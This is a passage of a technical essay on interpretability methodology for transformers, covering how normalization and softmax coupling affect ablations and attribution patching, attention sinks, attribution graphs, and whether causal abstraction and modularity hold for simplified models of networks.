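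In the model without normalization, the error in measuring each component's direct contribution to the logits was zero, because the logits are an exact sum of those contributions. But attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many patches at once from gradients, did not become significantly more accurate. Other nonlinear parts of the network, such as attention and the MLPs, are therefore more likely sources of its errors than normalization, which many researchers had blamed.

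These models are useful for study, but they differ from the original GPT-2 in more than their lack of normalization. Further training changed their weights, so some components may have taken on new computations. Heimersheim says it isn't known whether findings about the altered model would hold for the original.

### Freezing the denominator

Most researchers deal with normalization by freezing the denominators at their intact values. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing LayerNorm during ablations, or at least avoiding zero ablation, to keep the network closer to its normal states. Gong and colleagues' replay is a version of the same method.

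Heimersheim's models lend some support to freezing the denominators. He argues that because GPT-2 can perform almost as well without varying denominators, freezing them probably doesn't hide much important behavior. The entropy neurons are an exception, although the small rise in loss suggests that their benefit is modest.

Freezing the denominator is riskier within the layers than at the end of the network, because later components can still respond to the result. In the example with lengths 3 and 4, normalization always gives the next layer a vector of length 1. If a researcher removes the first component and keeps the denominator at 5, the next layer receives a vector of length 0.8, which never happens in ordinary use.

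### Breach of modularity or missing variable?

Suppose a researcher writes the contributions of the two components as separate equations, using the scale from the intact run:

Contribution of A = 0.2a

Contribution of B = 0.2b

Removing A changes B's coefficient from 0.2 to 0.25. This breaks modularity, as deleting the arrow from A to B did in the toy network. The failure disappears if the model includes the length as a variable:

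n = √(a² + b²)

Contribution of A = a/n

Contribution of B = b/n

These equations stay true whichever component the researcher removes. Freezing the denominator is then the intervention do(n = 5). So modularity holds when the diagram includes the shared denominator and fails when the diagram leaves it out.

The stream's length differs from the chamber shape in Cartwright's carburetor, though both enter several equations at once. The chamber's shape is a parameter, whereas the stream's length has its own equation. A researcher can override the length at a single normalization layer, or even for one component's contribution without overriding it for the others.

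Including the normalization denominators would crowd a circuit diagram. Each head in layer 0 of GPT-2 small would need arrows to 24 denominators, and each denominator would need arrows to whatever reads from the residual stream after it. Circuit diagrams leave these arrows out to stay readable. The omission matters little if the norm of the residual stream hardly changes during an ablation, which a researcher can check by recording it with and without the ablation. It matters a great deal for an entropy neuron, because nearly all of the neuron's effect passes through the denominator.

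## Competition for attention in the softmax

Dividing by the length of the residual stream vector couples all the components that write to one position. Inside an attention head, the softmax denominator couples all the positions that the head reads from. The weights in each row sum to 1, so changing one score changes every weight in that row.

### One score, every weight

If sᵢ is the score for position i before the softmax and Aᵢ is its weight afterwards, then

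∂Aᵢ/∂sⱼ = Aᵢ(δᵢⱼ − Aⱼ), where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give softmax weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A small increase in the first score raises the first weight at a rate of 0.223 and lowers the other two at rates of 0.163 and 0.060, so the total stays at 1. If a researcher masks the first position by setting its score to minus infinity, the other two weights roughly triple, to 0.731 and 0.269, although their scores have not changed.

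The ratio between the two surviving weights stays at about 2.72 because it equals exp(s₂ − s₃), which does not depend on the first score. A description of the head in terms of scores or ratios therefore remains true after masking, while the statement "the head gives the third position 9% of its weight" becomes false.

The softmax lies inside a single head's equation, so it causes no failure of modularity in a diagram whose components are whole heads. Modularity fails when the diagram has a separate arrow for each position that a head reads from. As with the length of the stream, adding the denominator as a variable restores modularity, but this requires a separate variable for every head at every position.

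### Two ways to remove a position

A researcher can mask a position, which makes the softmax redistribute its weight to the other positions, or set its weight to 0 after the softmax, which leaves the other weights unchanged. The table shows how each method changes the output of a head that copies one number from each position, with attention scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Numbers at the three positions | Intact output | First weight set to 0 | First position masked |
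|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.665 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.910 | 0.245 | 0.731 |
| 1, −1, 0 | 0.421 | −0.245 | −0.731 |

Setting the weight to 0 lowers the output by about 0.67 in every row. Masking lowers it by only 0.18 in the second row, where the next position holds the same information, and by 1.15 in the third row, where the next position holds the opposite.

In general, let M be the total weight on the positions that remain, and let μ(kept) and μ(removed) be the weighted averages of the values at the two sets of positions. The output then changes by

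(1 − M) × |μ(removed)| without rescaling

(1 − M) × |μ(kept) − μ(removed)| with rescaling

*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) makes the same comparison for models that read long texts. Rescaling could greatly reduce the number of tokens a model had to keep to perform nearly as well, though the benefit varied between models. Rescaling can also increase the error, as in the third row.

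Most researchers who block attention use masking. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) called the method attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They gave models prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct completion is "Apple", and stopped the last position from attending to selected earlier positions. They did this in all heads and several neighboring layers at once, using windows of nine layers in the 48-layer version of GPT-2 and five in the 28-layer GPT-J.

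Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues conclude that information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

Each knockout also increases attention to the positions it leaves open. When the subject is blocked, the heads give more weight to "is owned by", so the 60% drop reflects both the loss of the subject and the amplification of the remaining words. The figure overstates how much the subject matters if the amplified words favor other companies, and understates it if they also favor Apple. Repeating the knockout without rescaling the remaining weights would show how much of the drop comes from redistribution. The order of the two stages is probably more reliable than the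 size of the drops.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) masks one step of a model's written reasoning to measure how much a later token depends on it. The only effect on the other steps that it includes is the rescaling of their attention weights. The paper acknowledges that removing a step would also change the keys and values of the steps after it, but neglects this as a second-order effect. The effect might not be small when later steps build on the removed one.

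### Saturated attention and false negatives

Attention also causes trouble for attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in a component's activation by the gradient of the output. Researchers want this shortcut because patching activations one at a time takes a forward pass for each. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

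The gradient is misleading when an attention weight is close to 1. Suppose a head attends to two positions and the first one's score is 8 higher, which gives it a weight of 0.9997. The derivative A(1 − A) is then about 0.0003. If a patch lowers that score by 10, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by about 0.003. It actually falls by 0.88, because the other position's score is now 2 higher.

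Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the softmax with the patched key or query and using the gradient only from the attention weights onward. In the example, this gives the true change of 0.88. Applying the correction to all the keys and queries in the model takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In a test on Pythia-12B, keys and queries were prominent among the components whose importance attribution patching had missed, and the correction recovered many of them.

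They also found misses caused by self-repair. If a component has a direct effect of −3 and an indirect effect of +2.9, its total effect is −0.1, so a 3.4% error in estimating the indirect effect can make the estimated total zero. They correct for this by recalculating the gradient many times, blocking it at a different layer each time, and averaging the sizes of the results. Among the most serious misses this corrected for neurons, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects.

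*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a method that takes less compute. It screens every head with attribution patching, uses a reliability score to flag doubtful estimates, and applies a second-order correction only to those. For the saturated head above, a second-order term calculated at the intact score would barely improve the estimate, because the curve is so flat there that the estimated fall would increase only from 0.003 to 0.02.

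Recomputing the softmax does not help with redundancy. In the second row of the table, masking the first position has an effect of 0.18 and masking the second has an effect of 0.03, but masking both has an effect of 0.91. The small separate effects are correct, so better estimates of them would still be small.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* calls this attention self-repair and shows that it makes gradients vanish too. If gₖ is the effect on the output of a small change in weight k, then

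effect of a small change in score j = Aⱼ Σₖ Aₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

When all the positions with substantial weight hold the same information, the differences in the sum are close to zero. In the table's second row, the derivative of the output is 1 with respect to the first weight but only 0.06 with respect to the first score.

The paper found such cases in every input it tested, averaging between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The exact counts mean little because they depend on arbitrary thresholds. To address these cases, the paper flattens the softmax while calculating gradients, which brings in positions that hold different information and approximates the effect of changing several scores at once. This joint effect is the right one to measure when an upstream intervention would lower both scores, but not when it would lower only one, which calls for measuring that score's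 separate effect.

### Weight on the first token

In large models, much of the attention weight that a removal frees goes to a token that contributes almost nothing. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, often a special beginning-of-sequence marker. Researchers call this an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8.

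Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise. The first token's value vector is the shortest, so attending there adds very little to the residual stream. The head can therefore have almost no effect even though its attention weights must add up to 1.

Suppose such a head gives 0.80 to the sink, 0.15 to a name and 0.05 to a verb. Masking the name raises the verb's weight only to 0.059, since the sink takes most of the freed weight. Masking the sink instead raises the name to 0.75 and the verb to 0.25, five times their old weights, and turns a nearly idle head into an active one. So the same knockout can greatly amplify the remaining words in one head and barely change them in another. This also applies when a head shifts its own attention, as the copy suppression head in GPT-2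 small does after the name movers are removed.

Removing the sink can disrupt a model substantially. When Barbero and colleagues deleted the first token from Gemma 7B's input, changing one word ("greatest" to "best") disturbed the model's representations of the other words much more than it did with the token present. They argue that sinks are useful because they limit the mixing of information between positions. In a small model trained with a special marker always in first position, deleting the marker removed the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed marker formed a sink on whatever token came first, and *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) finds sinks at the first position in other models that have no special marker.

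Developers sometimes redistribute this weight on purpose. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) surveys methods for reducing hallucinations in models that process both text and images by moving weight from sink tokens to relevant parts of the image.

### Why attribution graphs freeze attention

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model produced one token on one prompt. To draw one, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the MLPs with a trained substitute made of features, which are units that are active on few inputs and often have a recognizable meaning. It then freezes the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values from the intact run, which makes the input to each feature exactly the sum of its incoming arrows.

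Without freezing, there would be no such sum, because a head multiplies a weight by a value, and both can depend on the same earlier feature. The scores are also products of this kind. If a query is 4x and a key is 5x, the score at x = 3 is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting x to 0 lowers the score by 180, but a gradient estimate gives a fall of 360, because it counts the change once through the query and again through the key.

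The graphs therefore show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't explain why the model attended there. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B among the options and omits the step where the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that for many prompts this makes the graphs "essentially useless".

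A graph of this kind also predicts the effects of interventions, but these predictions hold only if the attention patterns stay unchanged. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features, the predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later and much worse for effects many layers later. Changes in attention may be the reason, but errors in the substitute for the MLPs would have the same result.

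Researchers still freeze attention for convenience. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) treats attention as constant in language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) does the same in an image generator and leaves the causes of the attention pattern to future work.

### Tracing the scores

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in part of what is missing. The score is a product of a query and a key, so if the stream at each position is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

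score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢ · W gⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature fᵢ at the position that attends, bⱼ is the strength of feature gⱼ at the position it might attend to, and W combines the head's Q and K matrices. Listing the largest terms shows which pairs of features contributed most to the head attending to a position. In the full formula, bias and error terms account for what the features don't capture.

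In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads responded partly to features marking "Sally" as a name and partly to features marking it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. In the multiple-choice example, the heads responded to features marking an answer as correct, and moving those features to a different option changed the model's answer.

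In the experiment on "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get the effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that heads in later layers compensate by attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop, which would be a Hydra effect in the attention patterns, but they have not studied this closely. A graph with frozen attention could not show this response.

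An attention weight depends on the scores of rival positions, so explaining one score does not fully explain the weight. A score of 2 gives a weight of 0.665 against rivals with scores of 1 and 0. If the first rival's score rises to 4, the weight falls to 0.117, though every term in the formula for the original score is unchanged. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They can also list the terms for the rival positions, but finding the ones that matter takes manual inspection. Decomposing the difference between one score and the average of the others may help, since this difference is still linear in the scores and takes some account of the rivals.

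Other researchers look for structure in the queries and keys without a given list of features. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional signals from earlier components that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* divides the space where queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces the attention layers with sparse units. In a two-layer model, this gave a clear graph of induction that included the causes of attention, but the model was too small to show much else.

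### Attention without the sum constraint

One way to find out how much of this dependence comes from the softmax is to build models without it. In sigmoid attention, each weight depends only on its own score:

Aᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−sᵢ))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 now give weights of 0.881, 0.731 and 0.5. Masking the first position leaves the other two at 0.731 and 0.5, so a knockout removes only the masked position's contribution to the head.

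*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) compares small language models that calculate attention differently. The second column gives the percentage of heads with a sink on the first token.

| Attention | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the sum of the row | 30.24% | 3.74 |

The last two rows are the most informative, because they use the same function and differ only in whether the weights must add up to 1. Sinks almost vanish without that constraint and return with it, while the loss barely changes. The figure for plain sigmoid attention relies on substitute scores, since weights that don't add up to 1 aren't directly comparable. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a task in which a model must act only at a trigger token.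 A one-layer softmax model put nearly all its attention weight on the first position at all non-trigger tokens. A model with a different, unnormalized attention function did about as well and formed no sink.

Sigmoid attention also works on a larger scale. *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024) tested it on images, speech and text. For some of these tasks, replacing the softmax was not enough, and the models also needed a suitable starting value for a bias added to the scores, a particular way of encoding positions, or an extra normalization layer, the last of which would bring back some of the coupling between positions.

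These studies compared losses and attention sinks but did not measure recovery after an ablation. Sigmoid attention should prevent attention self-repair because it does not redistribute weight within a head. A later head could still compute a new score when the residual stream it reads has changed, so backup heads and lost erasure could still occur. Ablating matched heads in a softmax model and a sigmoid model trained on the same data would show how much of the total repair comes from redistribution and how much from these other mechanisms.

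## Whether modularity survives the step to a simpler causal model

Adding the missing denominators as variables keeps a transformer's equations modular, but the resulting model is far too large to understand. Researchers usually want a small causal model, such as "find the name that occurs twice and output the other one". Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a model correctly simplifies a large one. A correct simplification is modular over the interventions it covers. But a modular network also has summaries that are not modular, and some search methods will find a summary that seems to fit for almost any network.

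### Two routes to the same answer

Let L be the network and H the simple model. An abstraction needs two maps. The first, τ, turns a complete state of the network into values for the variables of H. The second, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on H. Geiger and colleagues call H an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(state of L after i) = state of H after ω(i)

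For a simpler causal model to match the network, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the simpler model. The second procedure assumes modularity, so the two agree only if the network behaves as though its high-level parts were modular.

In a constructive abstraction, each variable of H also has its own group of network variables. These groups do not overlap, and a leftover group contains the variables that H ignores. Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment of this kind combines three steps: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one.

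### An interchange intervention, worked through

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a circuit with four binary inputs:

B₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if x₃ = x₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

They pair it with a small neural network whose first hidden layer has four neurons:

H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

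H₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), H₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

With u = H₁ + H₂ and w = H₃ + H₄, the remaining layers amount to

Y = max(0, |u − w| − 0.99u − 0.99w)

Y is 0.01 if exactly one of the two pairs is unequal and 0 otherwise. The maps set B₁ to 1 when H₁ equals H₂, B₂ to 1 when H₃ equals H₄, and C to 1 when Y is 0.

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, runs the model on a base input and replaces some of its values with those from a source input. Here the base is (1, 1, 1, 0), the source is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the intervention replaces the values of H₁ and H₂.

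| Run | H₁, H₂ | H₃, H₄ | Y | C read from the network | C predicted by the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Base with H₁, H₂ from the source | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the last row, the circuit's prediction comes from setting B₁ to 0, its value on the source, and keeping B₂ at its base value of 0. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps in which the network and the simple model give the same output. There are 256 pairs of base and source for swapping B₁, another 256 for swapping B₂, and 4,096 combinations of a base and two sources for swapping both. The network matches the circuit in all of them.

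A rival circuit compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, then checks whether the two answers agree. It gives the right output on all 16 inputs, because both circuits output 1 exactly when an even number of the four bits are 1. Interchange interventions can still tell the circuits apart. If we align the rival's first comparison with H₁ and H₂, the rival predicts only half of the 256 swaps correctly, which is no better than guessing.

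The agreement covers only states that some input produces. Mean ablation would set H₁ and H₂ to 0.25 each, their average over the 16 inputs. Taken literally, the map classifies the first pair as equal, since the two neurons match. But u is now 0.5, and the network responds as it would to an unequal pair. Geiger and colleagues avoid this mismatch by leaving the maps undefined for such states. The abstraction then makes no prediction about mean ablation. This matters for transformers because so much of the evidence about them comes from ablations.

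### When settings are independent

For the circuit to be modular, it must be possible to set B₁ and B₂ separately. Geiger and colleagues make this precise with the idea of an intervention algebra. Ordinary interventions obey two laws:

- Interventions on different variables commute, so their order makes no difference.
- When two interventions target the same variable, the second cancels the first.

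A set of operations is an intervention algebra if it has the same structure as a set of ordinary interventions. Operations that replace a variable's equation with another function qualify, provided the replacement doesn't depend on the old equation. Flipping a binary variable doesn't qualify, because flipping twice restores the original value, whereas repeating an ordinary intervention has the same result as doing it once.

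Setting single digits of a number is their example of less obvious operations that pass. Starting from 347, setting the tens digit to 9 and the units digit to 0 gives 390 in either order, and then setting the tens digit to 2 gives 320. The digits behave like separate variables, although the system stores only one number.

Removing one feature direction from a transformer's residual stream may or may not interfere with removing another. For example, suppose the stream is (1, 1), two features point along f = (1, 0) and g = (0.6, 0.8), and removing a feature means subtracting the stream's component along its direction. Removing f and then g leaves (−0.48, 0.36), while removing g and then f leaves (0, −0.12). The order changes the result, and in the first case removing g makes the component along f nonzero again, which partly undoes the removal of f.

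A change of coordinates solves this problem. The stream (1, 1) equals 0.25f + 1.25g, and setting either coefficient to 0 leaves the other unchanged. Geiger and colleagues therefore define modular features as variables that form an intervention algebra after a one-to-one translation of the network's states. If there are more features than dimensions, however, no linear change of coordinates gives every feature its own coordinate, so some features cannot be set independently.

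The choice of coordinates also determines what it means to change one thing. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the Boolean system again with different variables:

D₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, otherwise 0

D₂ = 1 if an even number of inputs are 1, otherwise 0

C = D₂

The two versions translate one-to-one, with B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = 1 when D₁ equals D₂. On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), setting B₁ to 0 changes C from 0 to 1, but setting D₁ to 0 leaves C at 0. These results are consistent because changing B₁ while keeping B₂ fixed means changing both D₁ and D₂. Each version is modular with respect to its own interventions. Choosing between them requires specifying which physical operations count as setting a single variable. For the network above, swapping H₁ and H₂ favors the first version.

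### One setting with several realizations

Summaries most often lose modularity by merging states that have different effects. Total cholesterol is a well-known example from medicine. Ignoring smaller fractions, it is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which is associated with lower risk. Suppose, with invented numbers and treating both as causes, that

Change in risk = 0.1 × change in LDL − 0.2 × change in HDL

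A patient has an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50, so the total is 180. Raising the total to 200 through LDL increases the risk by 2 points, while raising it to 200 through HDL lowers the risk by 4. Both changes carry out do(total = 200), so no equation that gives risk as a function of the total alone can be right for both. Two correctly run trials that lower the total by the same amount with different drugs could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

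The detailed model is modular, since setting LDL or HDL leaves its equation for risk true. Only the simpler model fails, and it can fail in either of the ways that interventionists distinguish. Its equation for risk has total cholesterol on the right-hand side, so if setting the total makes that equation false, the model violates level invariance. Now suppose that HDL also causes a second disease and that only LDL varies in the population under study. The second disease won't vary with the total, so an analyst draws no arrow between them. Raising the total through HDL will then change the second disease, which violates modularity.

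Merging values is harmless when they all have the same effect. In a standard philosophical example, a trainer teaches a bird to peck at anything red. Changing a target from crimson to cyan has the same effect as changing it from scarlet to turquoise, so the model needs only "red" and "blue". Merging is also harmless in the Boolean network. B₁ = 0 has two realizations, with (H₁, H₂) at (1, 0) or (0, 1), but u is 1 in both cases and nothing later depends on which one occurs.

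Ablating a head resembles setting total cholesterol more than changing the bird's target, because "the head is off" can mean that its output was replaced with any of several values. These can have different effects, as they did for head 5.6. A circuit diagram with one on/off variable per head merges these cases. Researchers can split the variable, as a doctor would split total cholesterol into LDL and HDL, or restrict ω to one kind of replacement and claim nothing about the others.

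### Variables with shared parts

Summaries can also lose modularity because two high-level variables are made partly of the same things. This problem has had its fullest discussion in work on discrimination. In one well-known study, researchers sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and white-sounding names brought 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. It is natural to conclude that race caused the difference. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set out an objection to putting that conclusion into a causal model:

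1. Someone suffers direct racial discrimination only if their race causes them to be treated worse.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular.
3. Race is socially constructed, partly out of norms about names, schools, jobs and so on, so nobody can intervene on race while leaving all of these alone.
4. Therefore, causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

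Some defenders of causal models respond by replacing race with a variable that seems easier to isolate, such as other people's perception of race. Mossé and colleagues keep race as a variable but reject the assumption that all variables must belong to one model at one level of detail. In their account, race is a high-level variable, and names and schools are among the low-level variables that constitute it. Race can't change unless some of its constituents change, just as a target can't change from red to blue without changing shade. No causal arrow connects the two levels, so modularity doesn't require that they can be set separately.

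I think this answers the objection as stated but leaves two other difficulties, which a small example shows. Suppose that, in some job market, a white-sounding name raises the callback rate by 3 percentage points, and replacing Howard University, a historically Black university, with another school raises it by 2 points.

| Network variables aligned with race | Effect of race on callbacks | Can the model also include school as a separate variable? |
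|---|---|---|
| Name only | 3 points | Yes |
| Name and school | 5 points | No |

Under the second alignment, a model with both race and school as high-level variables would contain the school twice. An instruction to change race while holding school fixed would then be contradictory. The requirement that groups not overlap rules out such a model, so the analyst has to leave out one of the variables or define them differently.

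The other difficulty is choosing the alignment. Both rows describe the same employers, and no experiment on callbacks can determine whether attending Howard is part of what race is. Mossé and colleagues accept that this requires normative judgments, and consider it an advantage that their framework makes people state those judgments. A change of race, like a change in total cholesterol, can also be realized in many ways, and they say high-level interventions will often be ambiguous in this way.

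Researchers who study neural networks face fewer normative questions but the same problem of overlap. A causal model of GPT-2 small with one variable for "the name movers" and another for "the attention heads in layer 9" would include heads 9.6 and 9.9 in both, so no one could switch off the name movers while leaving all the heads in layer 9 on.

### Approximate abstraction

Trained networks rarely agree exactly with a simpler causal model, so researchers measure how closely the two agree. Geiger and colleagues define a score by choosing a way to compare two high-level states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic to summarize the comparisons. One such score, interchange intervention accuracy, compares only the final outputs and averages the results.

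They illustrate approximation with a model that adds whole numbers and a simpler model that adds only multiples of ten. If we round down, 37 + 48 = 85 becomes 80, but the simpler model adds 30 and 40 and gets 70. The error is 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. With evenly distributed digits, that happens 45% of the time, so the average error is 4.5 and the largest is 10. If every last digit is below 5, there is no error. The measured error of the same simple model therefore depends on which statistic and inputs we choose.

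Average accuracy can be especially misleading for swaps. Suppose a binary variable has the same value on 95% of inputs. Two randomly chosen inputs then differ in that variable only 9.5% of the time. If a researcher mistakenly aligns the variable with neurons that do nothing, the swaps will leave the output unchanged, which will be correct at least 90.5% of the time. An accuracy of 90% may therefore be no evidence for the alignment. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing only pairs for which the high-level model predicts a change in the output.

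Mossé and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion for merged variables, which requires the average effect of the low-level realizations to be very close to almost every one of their separate effects. Total cholesterol clearly fails it. If the two ways of raising the total are equally common, the average effect is −1 point, but the separate effects are +2 and −4.

### With a flexible enough map, almost anything fits

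A high-level variable doesn't usually have its own group of neurons, so researchers search for new coordinates in which it can be separated. Distributed alignment search trains an alignment map, a reversible function from a layer's activations to new coordinates. Researchers assign some of these coordinates to each high-level variable, swap them between inputs, convert the result back to activations and let the network continue. Training adjusts the map until the network's outputs match the algorithm's. The original method allowed only rotations and similar linear maps, which suit networks that store information linearly.

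Geiger and colleagues don't want to build that restriction into the theory, because some information may lie along curves. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without it the theory excludes very little. Any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, relative to interventions built from values that inputs produce, if four further conditions hold:

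- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always leave each layer in different states.
- At each layer, some state leads to every possible output.
- The network has enough variables, in a suitable order, to match those of the algorithm.

The reason is roughly that, if every input has its own state, a flexible map can determine the input from the state, calculate the algorithm's variables and put each one in its own coordinates. After a swap, the coordinates may form a combination that no input produces. The inverse map can send that combination to any state from which the network gives the required output. The network then appears to follow the algorithm, although the map has performed the algorithm's computation.

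The result does not apply to the small Boolean network because the network violates the second condition. Its first hidden layer is zero for both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), but x₁ equals x₃ only in the first input, so no map can recover the rival circuit's first comparison from that layer. Transformers generally do not violate the condition in this way, because Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers with randomly chosen weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct.

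Their experiments show that training can find such maps. They tested Pythia models on indirect object identification, using an algorithm whose one intermediate variable records which of two orders the names come in. A non-linear map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In a 410-million-parameter model that only began to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, while a linear map came close only in the fully trained model. Similarly, in the philosophy of computation, "triviality arguments" convinced many people that a mapping from physical states to computational ones is not enough to show that a system runs a program.

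Some abstractions can still be useful despite these results. A map that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names had low accuracy on others, so it had not found a variable that applies to names in general. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the perfect map from limited data. In another task, one algorithm's accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which they attribute to a map that was too small.

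Restricting maps to linear ones is a reasonable default. Sutter and colleagues advise it when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, but they concede that they cannot justify it in general. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, so these maps may also have learned part of the task.

### Testing for high-level modularity

Lin and Liu list two assumptions behind claims of causal abstraction: that the correspondence between network and model survives interventions, and that the search found a real alignment rather than a statistical artifact. A high accuracy score alone doesn't establish either. They also describe a case in which patching a direction that seemed to encode a feature changed the behavior as expected, but so did activating a perpendicular direction.

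A test of modularity should measure variables inside the network as well as the output. Suppose someone proposes a model of GPT-2 small in which the name movers and the backup heads each copy the right name independently and either group is enough. This model predicts that removing the name movers will barely change the output, which is what Gong and colleagues found. But it also predicts that the backup heads will contribute the same as before, and their contribution nearly tripled. The high-level model would therefore score well on the output even though it fails modularity. As in the toy network, the cause is a missing arrow, which can be found by setting the first variable and then reading the second.

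Researchers should also set several variables at once and compare the result with what the simple model predicts. Wang and colleagues' work on the S-inhibition heads comes close to this test. Reversing the position signal lowered the logit difference by 4.54, and reversing the name signal lowered it by 1.78. If the signals act independently and their effects add up, reversing both should lower it by 6.32, and the measured drop was 6.71. That is good evidence for two nearly separate signals, though it concerns only their effect on the output.

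Another check is to set the same high-level value in several ways. For the position signal, one could take the value from sentences with different names, templates and lengths, and measure the spread of effects as well as the average. A wide spread would mean that the variable merges states with different effects.

The alignment must be fixed before any of these tests, and the test inputs should contain names or sentence types that were not used to find it. The same search should also be run on a network with random weights and on a rival algorithm that gives the same outputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard similarly argue that questions about which mappings to allow are best explored in connection with generalization and prediction. If a map worked on new inputs, failed on the random network and predicted how the other variables respond, it would be hard to attribute its success to flexibility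 alone. Sutter and colleagues ran versions of the first two checks, and their non-linear maps failed on new inputs but succeeded on random networks.

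## Explaining systems that do not come apart into modular parts

A simple causal model of a network is useful only if a researcher can set its variables separately. Biologists face the same requirement when they divide an organism into parts, but many organisms compensate when they lose a part. Philosophers of science disagree about whether such compensation rules out mechanistic explanation or only makes it harder.

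### Near-decomposability

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) gave the standard account of why complex systems should have separable parts. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within each subsystem are strong and those between subsystems are weak but not negligible.

One of his examples is heat flowing through a building whose rooms are well insulated from each other but divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Suppose one room has two equal cubicles at 10 and 20 degrees and the room next door has two at 24 and 30. The temperatures soon even out at 15 in the first room and 27 in the second. Heat leaks slowly through the insulated wall until both rooms reach 21. One can therefore ignore the first room when predicting the second room's temperature over the first hour, and needs only the first room's average when predicting it over several days.

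Understanding Society's *Complex systems* (2011) describes a fully decomposable system as one whose behavior is just the sum of the independent behaviors of its parts. According to the essay, social systems probably don't nest as neatly as rooms in a building. For example, a business lobby can influence both a government's policies and a company's strategy, so it isn't a subsystem of either.

William Bechtel and Robert Richardson developed the idea into a scale in *Discovering Complexity* (1993). At the decomposable end, a part behaves in isolation much as it does in the system, so scientists can study the parts separately and then work out how they combine. At the integrated end, the organization of the whole helps determine what each part does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes the book as a model of discovery by decomposition and localization,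 and says scientists sometimes have to give up the assumption that each component has a definite location.

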